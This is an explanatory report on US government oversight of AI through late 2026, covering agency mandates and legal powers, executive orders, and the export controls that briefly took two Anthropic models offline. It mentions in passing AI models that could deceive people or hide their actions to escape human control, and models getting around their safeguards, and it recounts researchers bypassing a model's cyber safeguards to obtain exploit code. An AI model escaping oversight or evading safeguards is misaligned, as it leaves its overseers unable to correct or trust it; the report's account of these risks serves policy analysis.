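# How federal staffing and authority shape US government oversight of AI

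## Who oversees AI in the US government

No single US agency oversees artificial intelligence (AI). About a dozen federal bodies share the work, most of them much older than the technology. An office in the Commerce Department tests advanced AI models when their makers agree to it. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, runs classified tests of how well such models can hack. The Federal Trade Commission pursues companies that deceive their customers, whether or not AI is involved. The regulators of medicine and road vehicles apply laws from the last century to products that now contain AI. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law or created an AI regulator.

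Oversight here means finding out what AI systems can do and how people use them, setting rules or expectations, and acting when someone fails to meet them. Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The rest concerns ordinary products, such as cars that steer themselves or software that reads X-rays, and the government's own use of AI.

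The office at the center of that argument has had three names in three years. It began under President Biden in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would stay inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency (NIST 2025). On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence," and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence." Within two weeks news reports were calling the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report uses CAISI, which is still the more familiar abbreviation,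 for all three periods.

### Mandate, authority and capacity

An agency's mandate is the set of tasks that Congress, the president or the head of its department has assigned it. Its authority is its legal power to compel or forbid something. Its capacity consists of its staff, money, computing power and, if it tests AI, access to the models.

A federal office can have a mandate, legal authority or capacity without having the other two. For example, a hypothetical Elevator Office would have only a mandate if a president ordered it to check every elevator in the country, but it had two employees and no law let them into private buildings. It would have only authority if an old statute let it shut down dangerous elevators, but nobody had told it to look for them and its inspector posts were empty. It would have only capacity if it employed forty engineers and owned a test tower from a finished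 project, but had no current assignment and no right to enter buildings or shut down elevators.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI with car safety, where one agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), crash-tests cars with dummies inside, analyzes the results, shares them with the public, and sets national standards. Carmakers have to meet those standards.

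Within the Commerce Department, technical expertise in frontier AI and legal power over it sit in separate offices. CAISI has a long list of tasks and about $10 million a year from Congress. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but adds that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The department's export control officials hold the legal power. In 2026 the department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. CAISI appears to have tested the technology only days before, and its director was reportedly briefed on what it could do, but according to Transformer the evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision.

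Agencies can also lack access to the models themselves. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is responsible for helping defend the country's power grids, hospitals and banks against hackers. Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, a model able to carry out large cyberattacks on its own, CISA still could not use it, IFP reports. CISA's mandate had not changed, but it could not study a tool that attackers might soon have.

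### Where an agency's job and means come from

A new president can cancel executive orders and rearrange offices that earlier officials created, but only Congress can change a statute or the funding it has approved.

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. Federal power over private companies usually comes from statutes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, can keep an unapproved drug off the market because Congress gave it that power in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Agencies with such powers can often issue regulations, which are binding rules that fill in the details of a statute. A president's appointees can withdraw a regulation without Congress, but they generally have to propose the change, take public comments and be ready to defend their reasons in court.

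An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. With it a president can assign tasks, set deadlines and tell agencies how to use the powers they already hold. A president cannot use it to give an agency a power over companies that neither a statute nor the Constitution supplies. The next president can revoke it with a signature. Biden signed a broad order on AI, number 14110, on October 30, 2023, and Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. (The service is Congress's own policy research staff.)

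Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, shows that a president can give agencies new tasks without giving them new legal authority or money. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several agencies 60 days to set up classified testing of AI models' cyber capabilities. By the same deadline, they must design a voluntary system through which developers can show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. These provisions cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory license. The order also leaves every department's legal authority unchanged and is "subject to the availability of appropriations."

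The order has the Treasury lead a new clearinghouse, a joint effort with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the agencies would pay for this and other new duties.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns CAISI much of the work of tracking advanced AI and preparing the government for it. But the plan is a strategy document, which binds agencies even less than an order does. As IFP notes in a footnote, it recommends that agencies act but does not legally require them to.

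Congress controls funding through two kinds of law. An authorization sets up a program and may cap its funding, while an appropriation provides the money, usually a year at a time. Congress can pass either without the other. CAISI has no authorizing statute, yet Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal year 2026. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million for CAISI, according to Transformer, but if Congress passed the draft as written, the office would receive none of that money until Congress also passed an appropriation. A president can propose budgets and department heads can shift some funds between purposes, but only Congress can appropriate money. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's freedom to leave appropriated money unspent, although the Trump administration disputes how far that restriction reaches.

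How easily an office can be reorganized depends on who created it. The president needs Congress's approval to abolish or merge agencies established by statute, such as NIST. The last general law that let presidents fast-track such plans lapsed in 1984. A president can still replace the leaders of most agencies and change the agencies' priorities. Offices created by a department head are far easier to alter. Lutnick renamed CAISI and focused it more on national security and foreign AI without a vote in Congress, and a future secretary could change its work or close it the same way.

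People with quite different politics regard this as a weakness. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) urged Congress to authorize CAISI by statute so that a later administration could not easily redirect it. Transformer argues for much the same thing because it is concerned that the current White House has sidelined the office. A statute would prevent a single secretary from abolishing CAISI, but Congress could write the office's tasks into law and still give it no power over companies.

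### The main bodies in December 2026

CAISI is the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. CAISI also examines foreign models for backdoors and represents the United States abroad against foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. It also writes guidance, which companies are free to ignore. In December 2026, NIST was taking public comments on a CAISI draft about measuring "uplift," the added ability that a person gains from using AI.

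The other bodies differ widely in what they can demand, and from whom.

| Body | Main work on AI | Source of its power | Can it compel anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests US and foreign models; makes testing agreements with developers | Decisions of the Commerce secretary; no statute of its own | No |
| NIST, apart from CAISI | Develops measurement methods, guidelines and voluntary standards | NIST's founding statute and later laws on AI research | No |
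| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | Controls exports of AI chips and other sensitive technology | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Yes: exporters, who need a license for controlled items |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Runs classified cyber tests; its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | Executive Order 14409 and older national security powers | Not AI developers, who take part by choice |
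| CISA (Homeland Security) | Defends civilian federal networks; helps operators of critical infrastructure obtain AI tools for defense | Cybersecurity statutes; Executive Order 14409 for its newest tasks | Yes: civilian federal agencies, through binding directives. It has no general power over AI developers |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Pursues unfair or deceptive business practices, including those that involve AI | Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 | Yes: most companies, which must answer its demands for information and obey its orders |
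| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Sets rules for how agencies buy and use AI | Budget and procurement statutes, laws on government AI, presidential orders | Yes: federal agencies. It reaches suppliers only through contract terms |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; Office of the National Cyber Director | Advise the president and coordinate agencies | The statutes that created them; presidential orders | No |
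| Energy Department laboratories | Contribute supercomputers and weapons expertise to AI research and testing | Energy and nuclear security statutes; presidential directives | No: they work with AI companies by agreement |
| FDA | Reviews medical devices that contain AI | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Yes: makers need its permission to sell many kinds of device |
| NHTSA | Sets vehicle safety standards and investigates defects, including in automated driving | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 | Yes: carmakers, which must meet its standards and recall unsafe vehicles |

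The federal bodies that can compel companies mostly do so under laws that Congress wrote for other problems, such as exports, dishonest selling, medicines and cars. Those laws apply to AI when it is part of a product or transaction they already cover. For example, an AI-based heart monitor needs FDA clearance, but the general-purpose model it was built on may never come before a regulator. The bodies that study frontier models directly, CAISI and the NSA, depend on the developers' consent.

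Executive Order 14409 divides the work on those models among still more agencies. The NSA's director decides which models pass the classified threshold of cyber capability that makes them "covered frontier models." The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for the voluntary system of early access, and they consult the White House and NIST. The order does not name CAISI. The Congressional Research Service listed the order's tasks by lead agency, putting the NSA first for early access to covered models and the Treasury first for a voluntary framework under which companies disclose their models. These two tasks are hard to tell apart in the order itself. The service also judged it unclear which organizations should do the technical work of building the tests, and with what resources.

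The laboratories' role is less visible but could be important. Testing whether a model helps someone build a nuclear or biological weapon takes knowledge that CAISI's staff may lack and that the government often classifies, so IFP expects CAISI to develop such tests with the Energy Department or Homeland Security. In a national security memorandum signed three days after the order, Trump also told the Energy secretary and defense and intelligence officials to help AI companies protect their data centers and technology.

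The White House coordinates federal oversight of AI, and Trump has created a task force to do it, called the Super Intelligence Force. On October 4, 2026, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its members include the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton can convene these officials, but their membership gives the task force no power over companies. If it wants documents from a company, for example, the FTC still has to demand them under its own statute.

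CAISI's reporting lines have become less clear. It remains part of NIST, whose director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting head in July 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, cites a White House official who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that by early November CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Formally, they still reported through Raman to Lutnick.

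## Mandate: how the assigned work changed from Biden to Trump

The federal government's list of AI risks has changed several times since 2023. Biden's list ranged from biological weapons to biased hiring software. Trump removed discrimination and added Chinese AI models and political bias in American ones. He kept cyberattacks and biological weapons, although his first AI order mentioned neither.

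### Biden's order of October 2023

Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), ran to 36 pages in the Federal Register. It set out eight principles, starting with safety and security. The others covered competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and leadership abroad. The order gave nearly every large department at least one task, usually with a deadline of a year or less.

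For the most dangerous systems, Biden used the term "dual-use foundation model." Such a model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and works in many settings. It must also be good, or easy to make good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

- helping people without expertise make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
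- carrying out powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- escaping human control or oversight by deceiving people or hiding what it is doing

A model met the definition even if its maker had added safeguards against these uses. AI researchers call the last example loss of control, which many people still regarded as speculative in 2023.

Biden told the Commerce secretary to make developers of these models report to the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. Companies would have to describe their training plans, who held the finished model and how they protected it from theft. They would also have to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Until NIST wrote guidance for such tests, the reports had to include the results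 of any tests a company had run on biological weapons, software flaws or a model's ability to copy itself. The requirement applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

Other agencies had to build the government's own knowledge. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and to start work on measuring harmful capabilities, especially in hacking and biology. The Energy Department also had 270 days to plan tools for checking whether a model's answers could create nuclear, chemical or biological hazards. Homeland Security had to study how AI might help someone make such weapons and recommend to the president how to regulate or oversee those models.

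The civil rights tasks were just as specific. The attorney general had to coordinate enforcement of discrimination law where AI was involved and report on the use of AI in sentencing, parole and policing. The Labor Department had to advise federal contractors on hiring software. The housing department had to explain how tenant-screening programs that draw on eviction or criminal records could break the Fair Housing Act. The Agriculture Department had to tell state and local offices how people could appeal to a human if software cut off their benefits.

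The order gave NIST much of the testing work but did not mention a safety institute. A few days later, the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do that work. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. The institute's tasks therefore came largely from Biden's instructions, but the department had created it, and it did not close when Trump revoked the order.

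### Repeal and a new mission

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), three days later. The new order is about two pages long. It calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and makes American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. It lists national security among the purposes of that dominance but does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI.

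Trump's order gave its main tasks to a small group of White House officials. They had 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions. Agencies could keep any measure that did not conflict with the new policy, and the safety institute stayed open. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), an article for the Arms Control Association, overstates the order by describing it as an instruction to end all of Biden's measures for regulating advanced models.

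Lutnick gave the institute its new mission that June. In announcing it, he dropped the word "safety" and complained that earlier officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The institute would still test for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, as it had under Biden. Its new tasks were to search for backdoors in foreign models and work against foreign regulation.

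Lutnick asked CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, which seems to favor dangers that a test can show today over those that researchers expect from later models. An evaluator can measure whether a model finds a flaw in a web server, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a future model would resist being shut down. Neither loss of control nor discrimination is among the examples on CAISI's task list.

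### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to Klare, the plan treats AI as a race, mainly against China, and blames "unnecessary regulatory barriers" for slowing American companies. The same plan gives CAISI more oversight work than any earlier document had.

IFP sorted the tasks in the plan and in Lutnick's announcement into four kinds of work: bringing AI experts into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring the technology, and sharing the results. As part of the monitoring, CAISI would check American and foreign models for dangerous capabilities, look for backdoors and Chinese Communist Party propaganda in the foreign ones, and track how widely other countries use them. It would also work with intelligence agencies to study how foreign governments and companies use AI.

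The plan proposes a center through which companies could warn each other about attacks that use AI. Homeland Security would run it with CAISI and the national cyber director. If criminals used an AI model to break into a bank, for example, the bank would report how they did it, and the center would alert other banks and utilities so they could fix the same weakness.

The plan also brought back loss of control, but as a research subject, whereas Biden had wanted developers to report evidence of such dangers. IFP's list includes work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model from causing harm even if it tries to) and resistance to attacks.

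Biden had treated algorithmic discrimination as a danger of AI. The plan took the opposite approach to bias, recommending that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), also objects to Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination." It argues that the ban might push models into giving false answers to avoid unequal results.

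The plan's tasks are only recommendations, so they lack the force of Biden's deadlines. An agency that ignores them may displease the White House, but it would not be violating an order.

### Mythos and the withdrawn May draft

Security moved to the top of the agenda in spring 2026, after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview. The White House hurriedly set up an interagency task force, according to IFP, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Anthropic and the administration tried to restrict access to Mythos. Klare writes that experts soon realized other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or would have them before long. Restricting access to one model would not be enough, and the government would have to strengthen the systems such models could attack.

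The Action Plan had asked CAISI to help prevent this kind of surprise. CAISI had held the task for about nine months but, in IFP's view, had never had the resources to carry it out. IFP found the government largely unprepared, despite more than a year of warnings.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on May 21 but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's briefing for clients, attributes the decision to objections reportedly raised by David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) links the delay to industry fears of overregulation.

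Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, kept much of the draft. The biggest known change was to the government's early access to new models. According to Washington Technology, an outline of the draft had offered the government 90 days with a model before its public release, and the final order cut this to 30. Even under a voluntary system, a developer that releases a new model every few months could lose most of its lead over competitors in 90 days. The final order also directs the Commerce secretary to work through NIST's director when helping to design the classified tests, whereas the draft's version of that instruction did not mention the director.

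Trump did not present the order as a change of course. Its opening, in the Federal Register (2026), praises the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers, but acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations." Its policy statement promises to protect government and private computer systems from outside threats and American technology from theft by adversaries.

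Klare attributes the administration's new caution not only to Mythos but also to evidence of AI models getting around their safeguards and to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its Claude models. Of these, Mythos best explains the June order, which sets up tests of cyber capability but none for biological weapons or for models that escape human control.

The dispute with Anthropic had more influence on the national security memorandum that Trump signed the same week. The memorandum lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. It also requires defense and intelligence agencies to test their AI systems rigorously and forbids them to use advanced AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans. Klare sees these limits as a break with Trump's earlier directives, though they depart less from the approach of Biden, whose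 2023 order called for a memorandum on managing the risks of military and intelligence AI, including risks to people's rights.

### "Super intelligence"

The order of September 29, 2026, told agencies to call AI "super intelligence" but did not change their tasks. Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, complaining that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between that name and "superior intelligence." The poll drew more than 50,000 votes, 65% of them for "super intelligence." Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, notes that the order cites no other consultation.

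Agencies must now use "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. They do not have to rewrite old regulations or contracts. *AI by any other name?*, Dickey's analysis for privacy lawyers, stresses that the new term covers exactly what federal law already calls AI. Biden's order and Trump's first AI order used the same legal definition, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. An ordinary spam filter could meet that definition, so a federal agency may now have to call it super intelligence.

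AI companies, by contrast, usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that goes beyond human abilities, as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out. Readers of a federal report on the risks of "SI" would therefore have to check whether it is about hiring software or machines more capable than any person. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

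The order gave Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days (until November 28) to propose a definition of super intelligence for Congress and to advise on changing existing references to AI in statutes. A narrower definition could eventually exempt some systems from laws that rely on the current one.

### The science advisers' report

The Super Intelligence Force took up the question of risk at its first official meeting, on October 15, 2026. It agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel that advises the president. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists three subjects:

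- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both peaceful and harmful uses
- model control and accountability

These are close to the three dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model. "Model control" could cover anything from who may use a model to whether people can stop one that misbehaves. The task force has shown some interest in the second meaning, since it also told AI companies to report incidents of rogue behavior, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On December 3, its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines under a nonbinding accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

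The council can advise the president to have an agency test for loss of control, but cannot assign the work. The task force has 120 days from mid-October, or until February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI.

### Did Trump drop AI safety?

The table shows which bodies were assigned work on each risk under the main texts up to June 2026. A dash means the text assigned no specific task on that risk.

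| Risk | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's first AI order, January 2025 | Lutnick's mission for CAISI, June 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and civil rights | Justice, Labor, Housing, Health, Agriculture | — | — | — | — |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Energy, Homeland Security, Defense, White House science office | — | CAISI | CAISI, probably with Energy or Homeland Security | — |
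| Cyberattacks | NIST, Homeland Security, Defense, Treasury | — | CAISI | CAISI, Homeland Security, national cyber director | NSA, Treasury, CISA and others |
| Loss of human control | Commerce, through developers' reports | — | — | CAISI and DARPA, as research | — |
| Foreign AI models | — | — | CAISI | CAISI | — |
| Political bias and censorship | — | Raised as a problem, with no separate task | Raised as a complaint, with no separate task | NIST; CAISI for Chinese models | — |
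| Does the text bind agencies? | Yes | Yes | Yes, within Commerce | No | Yes |

Critics often say that Trump dropped AI safety, which is largely true for discrimination. The laws survived, so a landlord whose software rejects tenants because of their race still violates the Fair Housing Act. But the housing department is no longer under a presidential order to explain how the act applies to such software, and no later text in the table assigns that job to anyone.

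Trump also ended the plan for mandatory reporting. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring developers to report regularly, but had not finalized it when Biden left office. Under Executive Order 14409, developers choose whether to show the government their models.

The criticism is mostly wrong about weapons and hacking. CAISI is the old institute under a new name, and part of its money came from a federal technology fund that had agreed to support the institute before Lutnick's announcement. That money was for evaluating what AI models could do, whether beneficial or harmful. IFP counts it toward CAISI's current budget because the work still matches the office's tasks.

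Other projects survived in a similar way. Biden wanted federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, to make it harder to obtain the materials for a dangerous virus. The Action Plan recommends nearly the same thing. Biden also had the Defense and Homeland Security departments test AI for finding and fixing flaws in government software. The clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409 extends that idea to hospitals, banks and utilities.

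The criticism was more accurate in early 2025 than it is now. For about four months after Trump's first AI order, the institute had neither Biden's instructions nor a new mission from Lutnick. The risk of losing control of AI did not reappear until July 2025, when a nonbinding plan included it as a research topic. It appeared again in October 2026 as part of an advisory report.

Trump gave CAISI the job of examining models built abroad, which Biden's order had not assigned to any agency. Biden's order did have cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on American computers. Trump also changed who decides which American models need special attention. Biden had left that decision to the Commerce secretary, who would set a public threshold based mainly on computing power. Executive Order 14409 gives it to the director of the NSA, who uses a classified test.

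## Authority: what the law lets agencies compel

The NSA's classified test determines which models get the government's closest attention, but a developer whose model crosses the threshold has no new legal duty. To force a developer to act, agencies must use older statutes, each with its own trigger and limits.

| Statute and enforcer | What triggers it | What it can force | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
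| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Commerce) | Controlled goods or technology going abroad, or to a foreign national in the US | A license before the transfer, backed by criminal and civil penalties | Use by Americans at home; possibly remote use of a model by anyone |
| Defense Production Act of 1950 (the president, who can delegate it) | A national defense need | Priority for defense orders; answers to government questions about industry | The power to ask questions does not include a power to block a release |
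| Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Documents, testimony and, through orders, changes in conduct | No approval of products before sale |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (Justice) | Intentional access to a computer without authorization | Prosecution; victims can also sue | Accidents, and most preventive measures |
| Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDA) | A product intended for medical use | FDA permission before many devices go on sale; recalls | General-purpose models that nobody sells for medical use |
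| National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (NHTSA) | A safety defect or a breach of a vehicle standard | Recalls, crash reports and fines | No approval before sale |

### How Commerce took Mythos and Fable offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both ran on the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable was for the general public and had safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

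Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Lutnick.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which privately informs one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, traces it to two legal provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A Commerce regulation lets the department require a license if an item might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. An export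 control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its power to impose interim controls.

Anthropic now needed a license to send either model abroad, move it between foreign countries or release it to a foreign national inside the United States. The last of these is a "deemed export," meaning the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but not permanent US residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to Bloomberg (2026), which saw the letter.

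American citizens could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. That day, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later reported that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and some of Anthropic's own weaker models, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

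Lutnick signed the order, but it is less clear who persuaded him. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler denied acting on a phone call and said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Transformer instead describes a struggle for influence among David Sacks, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Both accounts could be partly right, since officials may have had CAISI's findings and still decided for other reasons.

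Access returned in two steps. In another letter on June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline. On June 30 he withdrew the June 12 controls entirely, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

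In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them. The department obtained the technical fix and these commitments in 18 days, without publishing a rule.

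### Is using a model an export?

Someone in Paris who asks Fable a question receives only an answer. The model stays on a server, and the user never sees its source code or its weights (the numbers that training produces). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such an exchange as releasing the model's technology.

The department's past advisory opinions support that view. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

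Commerce could reply that access can be enough to copy a model. In distillation, a rival laboratory sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the export rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

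The letter was also much broader than the military intelligence rule it cited. That rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick restricted foreign nationals from all countries, including allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

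Other laws probably would not have fit any better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Treasury uses for sanctions, lets the president restrict some dealings with foreigners. But it protects the exchange of "informational materials," and an AI model's answers might count as such.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also raised procedural objections in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law prescribes for identifying emerging technologies, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first.

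Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, took the question to court on June 23. Legion had built Fable into its software for drafting and managing legal cases and employed developers in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted but left other developers not knowing whether the department could impose similar controls on them.

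### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government. A source told Axios that this was the treatment for models with "Mythos-like" capability. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch.

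OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to about 20 companies on June 26, although it had not expected the government to approve each customer. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company objected to making this arrangement the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. While CAISI ran more tests, OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer the center's questions. On July 7 OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on July 9.

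A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official cited Trump's June order, under which testing is voluntary. That seems legally right, since no public order barred OpenAI from launching in June. But OpenAI was negotiating less than two weeks after a Commerce Department letter had forced its main competitor to withdraw two models. Fear of a similar letter probably made refusal look riskier, though it cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had been working with the government on the launch since before then.

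### The Defense Production Act

Biden had wanted to learn about dangerous models much earlier, during training. His 2023 order relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information needed to carry out the act. Anyone who willfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Commerce Department has long used this power to survey defense industries, for example to check whether the country makes enough of a particular component.

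In January 2024 the Biden White House announced that the department had begun using the act to make developers report on their most powerful systems. That September BIS proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report every quarter on very large computing clusters and on any training runs above the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations that were under way or planned within six months. BIS could then send questions about safety tests, cybersecurity and who held the model's weights, and companies would have 30 days to answer.

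The rule would not have let BIS stop a training run or reject a model. Its main legal weakness was that it applied a law about defense production to companies that mostly sold chatbots. The Biden administration argued that the military needed to know whether it could rely on these models and whether adversaries might steal or misuse them. No court decided whether the law allowed this, because Trump revoked Biden's order before BIS finished the rule.

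The act did not change when Trump took office, and a later president could propose a similar rule. But most of the act is temporary, so such a rule would depend on Congress continuing to renew the act. The act also gives the government other powers, such as making companies put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders. That could help the Pentagon get computing power in an emergency, but it is poorly suited to making a commercial model safer.

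### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

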